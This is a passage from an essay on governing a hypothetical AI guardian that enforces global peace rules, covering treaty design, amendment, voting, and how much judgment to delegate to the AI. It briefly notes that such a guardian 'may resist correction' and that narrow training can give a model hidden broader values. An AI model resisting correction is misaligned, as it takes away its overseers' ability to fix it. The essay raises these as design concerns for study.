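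Power would also be hard to measure once the guardian had banned war. An army that could never fight would give a country little leverage in negotiations, so Russia would want the guardian to count its warheads as power, while Japan would want it to count money.

Neyman is optimistic about compromise because the American states agreed on a constitution despite their disputes over matters such as the slave trade. The precedent does show that a wide range of deals can be better for every party than no deal. It also shows that a deal can harm people who had no part in negotiating it. Enslaved people had no seat at the convention, and the states agreed that Congress couldn't ban the import of slaves before 1808, so a guardian enforcing the deal would have had to let slave ships land for twenty years.

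Negotiators often leave a difficult clause vague so that both sides can sign, which passes the dispute to whoever interprets the clause. Dong and colleagues found little sign that vagueness wins public support. In four online consultations in Taiwan and Austria, vaguer statements didn't attract more agreement across opposing groups. In a British experiment, vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" answers and more lukewarm ones. A precise treaty for a guardian might therefore lose little public support, though diplomats arguing over Taiwan may have stronger reasons to be vague than people rating statements on a website.

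People would also need a way to change the rules. Neyman would require a consensus of the major powers. The text wouldn't name them, so that today's powers don't keep a veto after they have declined, but someone would then have to decide which countries were still major powers. Requiring consensus also makes change rare. If five powers each had an independent 60 per cent chance of supporting a good amendment, all five would support it only 8 per cent of the time, while at least three would support it 68 per cent of the time.

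Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could take updates from "legitimate authorities", such as a vote by everyone to add a prohibition. A vote is fairer to Niger than a bargain between powers, but it would also let a majority ban blasphemy everywhere. The ban would be perfectly enforced, and nobody could flee it. Someone would also have to decide who could vote, since a person living as software might copy herself a billion times before the vote. Voting between galaxies would be extremely slow. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so its votes would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and the result would take as long to get back.

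Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad rule or a captured panel. But anyone planning a conquest would also know when to be ready, unless people had agreed on replacement arrangements by then.

### Leaving the definitions to the AI

The supplement on space in *AI 2040* would leave the exact definitions of torture and slavery to advanced superintelligences. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* asked why AIs that could do this wouldn't soon be able to solve the rest of moral philosophy too, so that the delegates could ask them what an ideal civilisation looks like before negotiating a treaty. One of the scenario's writers replied that handing such questions to the AIs was basically the right approach, but conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy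 might be very difficult and might not happen by default.

The exchange shows a difficulty with limiting a guardian to one small job. If people trust its moral judgment enough to let it define torture, they have less reason to keep it away from other moral questions, and if they don't, they shouldn't let it write the definition. They could check its answers against their own intuitions in easy cases, but they want its help with hard cases, where their intuitions conflict or they have none.

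In the same discussion, a commenter describes a believer who tells his AI to keep him faithful to his religion. A guardian that has to prevent brainwashing must decide whether the AI is carrying out the man's free choice or taking away his freedom to change his mind. One popular answer is to ask what he would want after much longer reflection. But another commenter reports a common worry that a version of him who had thought for a thousand years might be so alien that the present man wouldn't accept his conclusions. The guardian would also have to choose how the imagined reflection would proceed, and that choice could determine the answer.

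Letting the AI define force and fraud gives power to it and to the people who trained it. A commenter on Neyman's post pointed to experiments in which training a model on one narrow task changed its values much more broadly. The commenter inferred that a guardian would probably have many values besides keeping the peace, and that nobody could trust it to be politically neutral. Those other values would matter most in unclear cases, because the rule doesn't settle those cases.

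AI companies are giving their models more room for judgment. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways (*Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic wants Claude to apply broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules, because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares this to trusting senior professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists. OpenAI also gave its models more room for judgment when it revised its Model Spec in October.

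This suggests that long lists of rules don't work well enough even for chatbots, which is a problem for anyone who wants a guardian with little discretion. The comparison isn't exact, because a chatbot meets a wider variety of requests and its makers can correct it later, whereas a guardian has a narrower job and may resist correction. Anthropic also keeps some firm limits, called hard constraints, on a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour, since firm limits are more predictable and easier to test.

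A guardian's designers might therefore try to build it almost entirely from hard constraints. A constraint against helping someone make a biological weapon works well because people mostly agree about what a biological weapon is. But a guardian can't apply an equally firm-looking rule, "Never use force except against aggression," to the smoke from a stove until someone has decided whether smoke counts as aggression.
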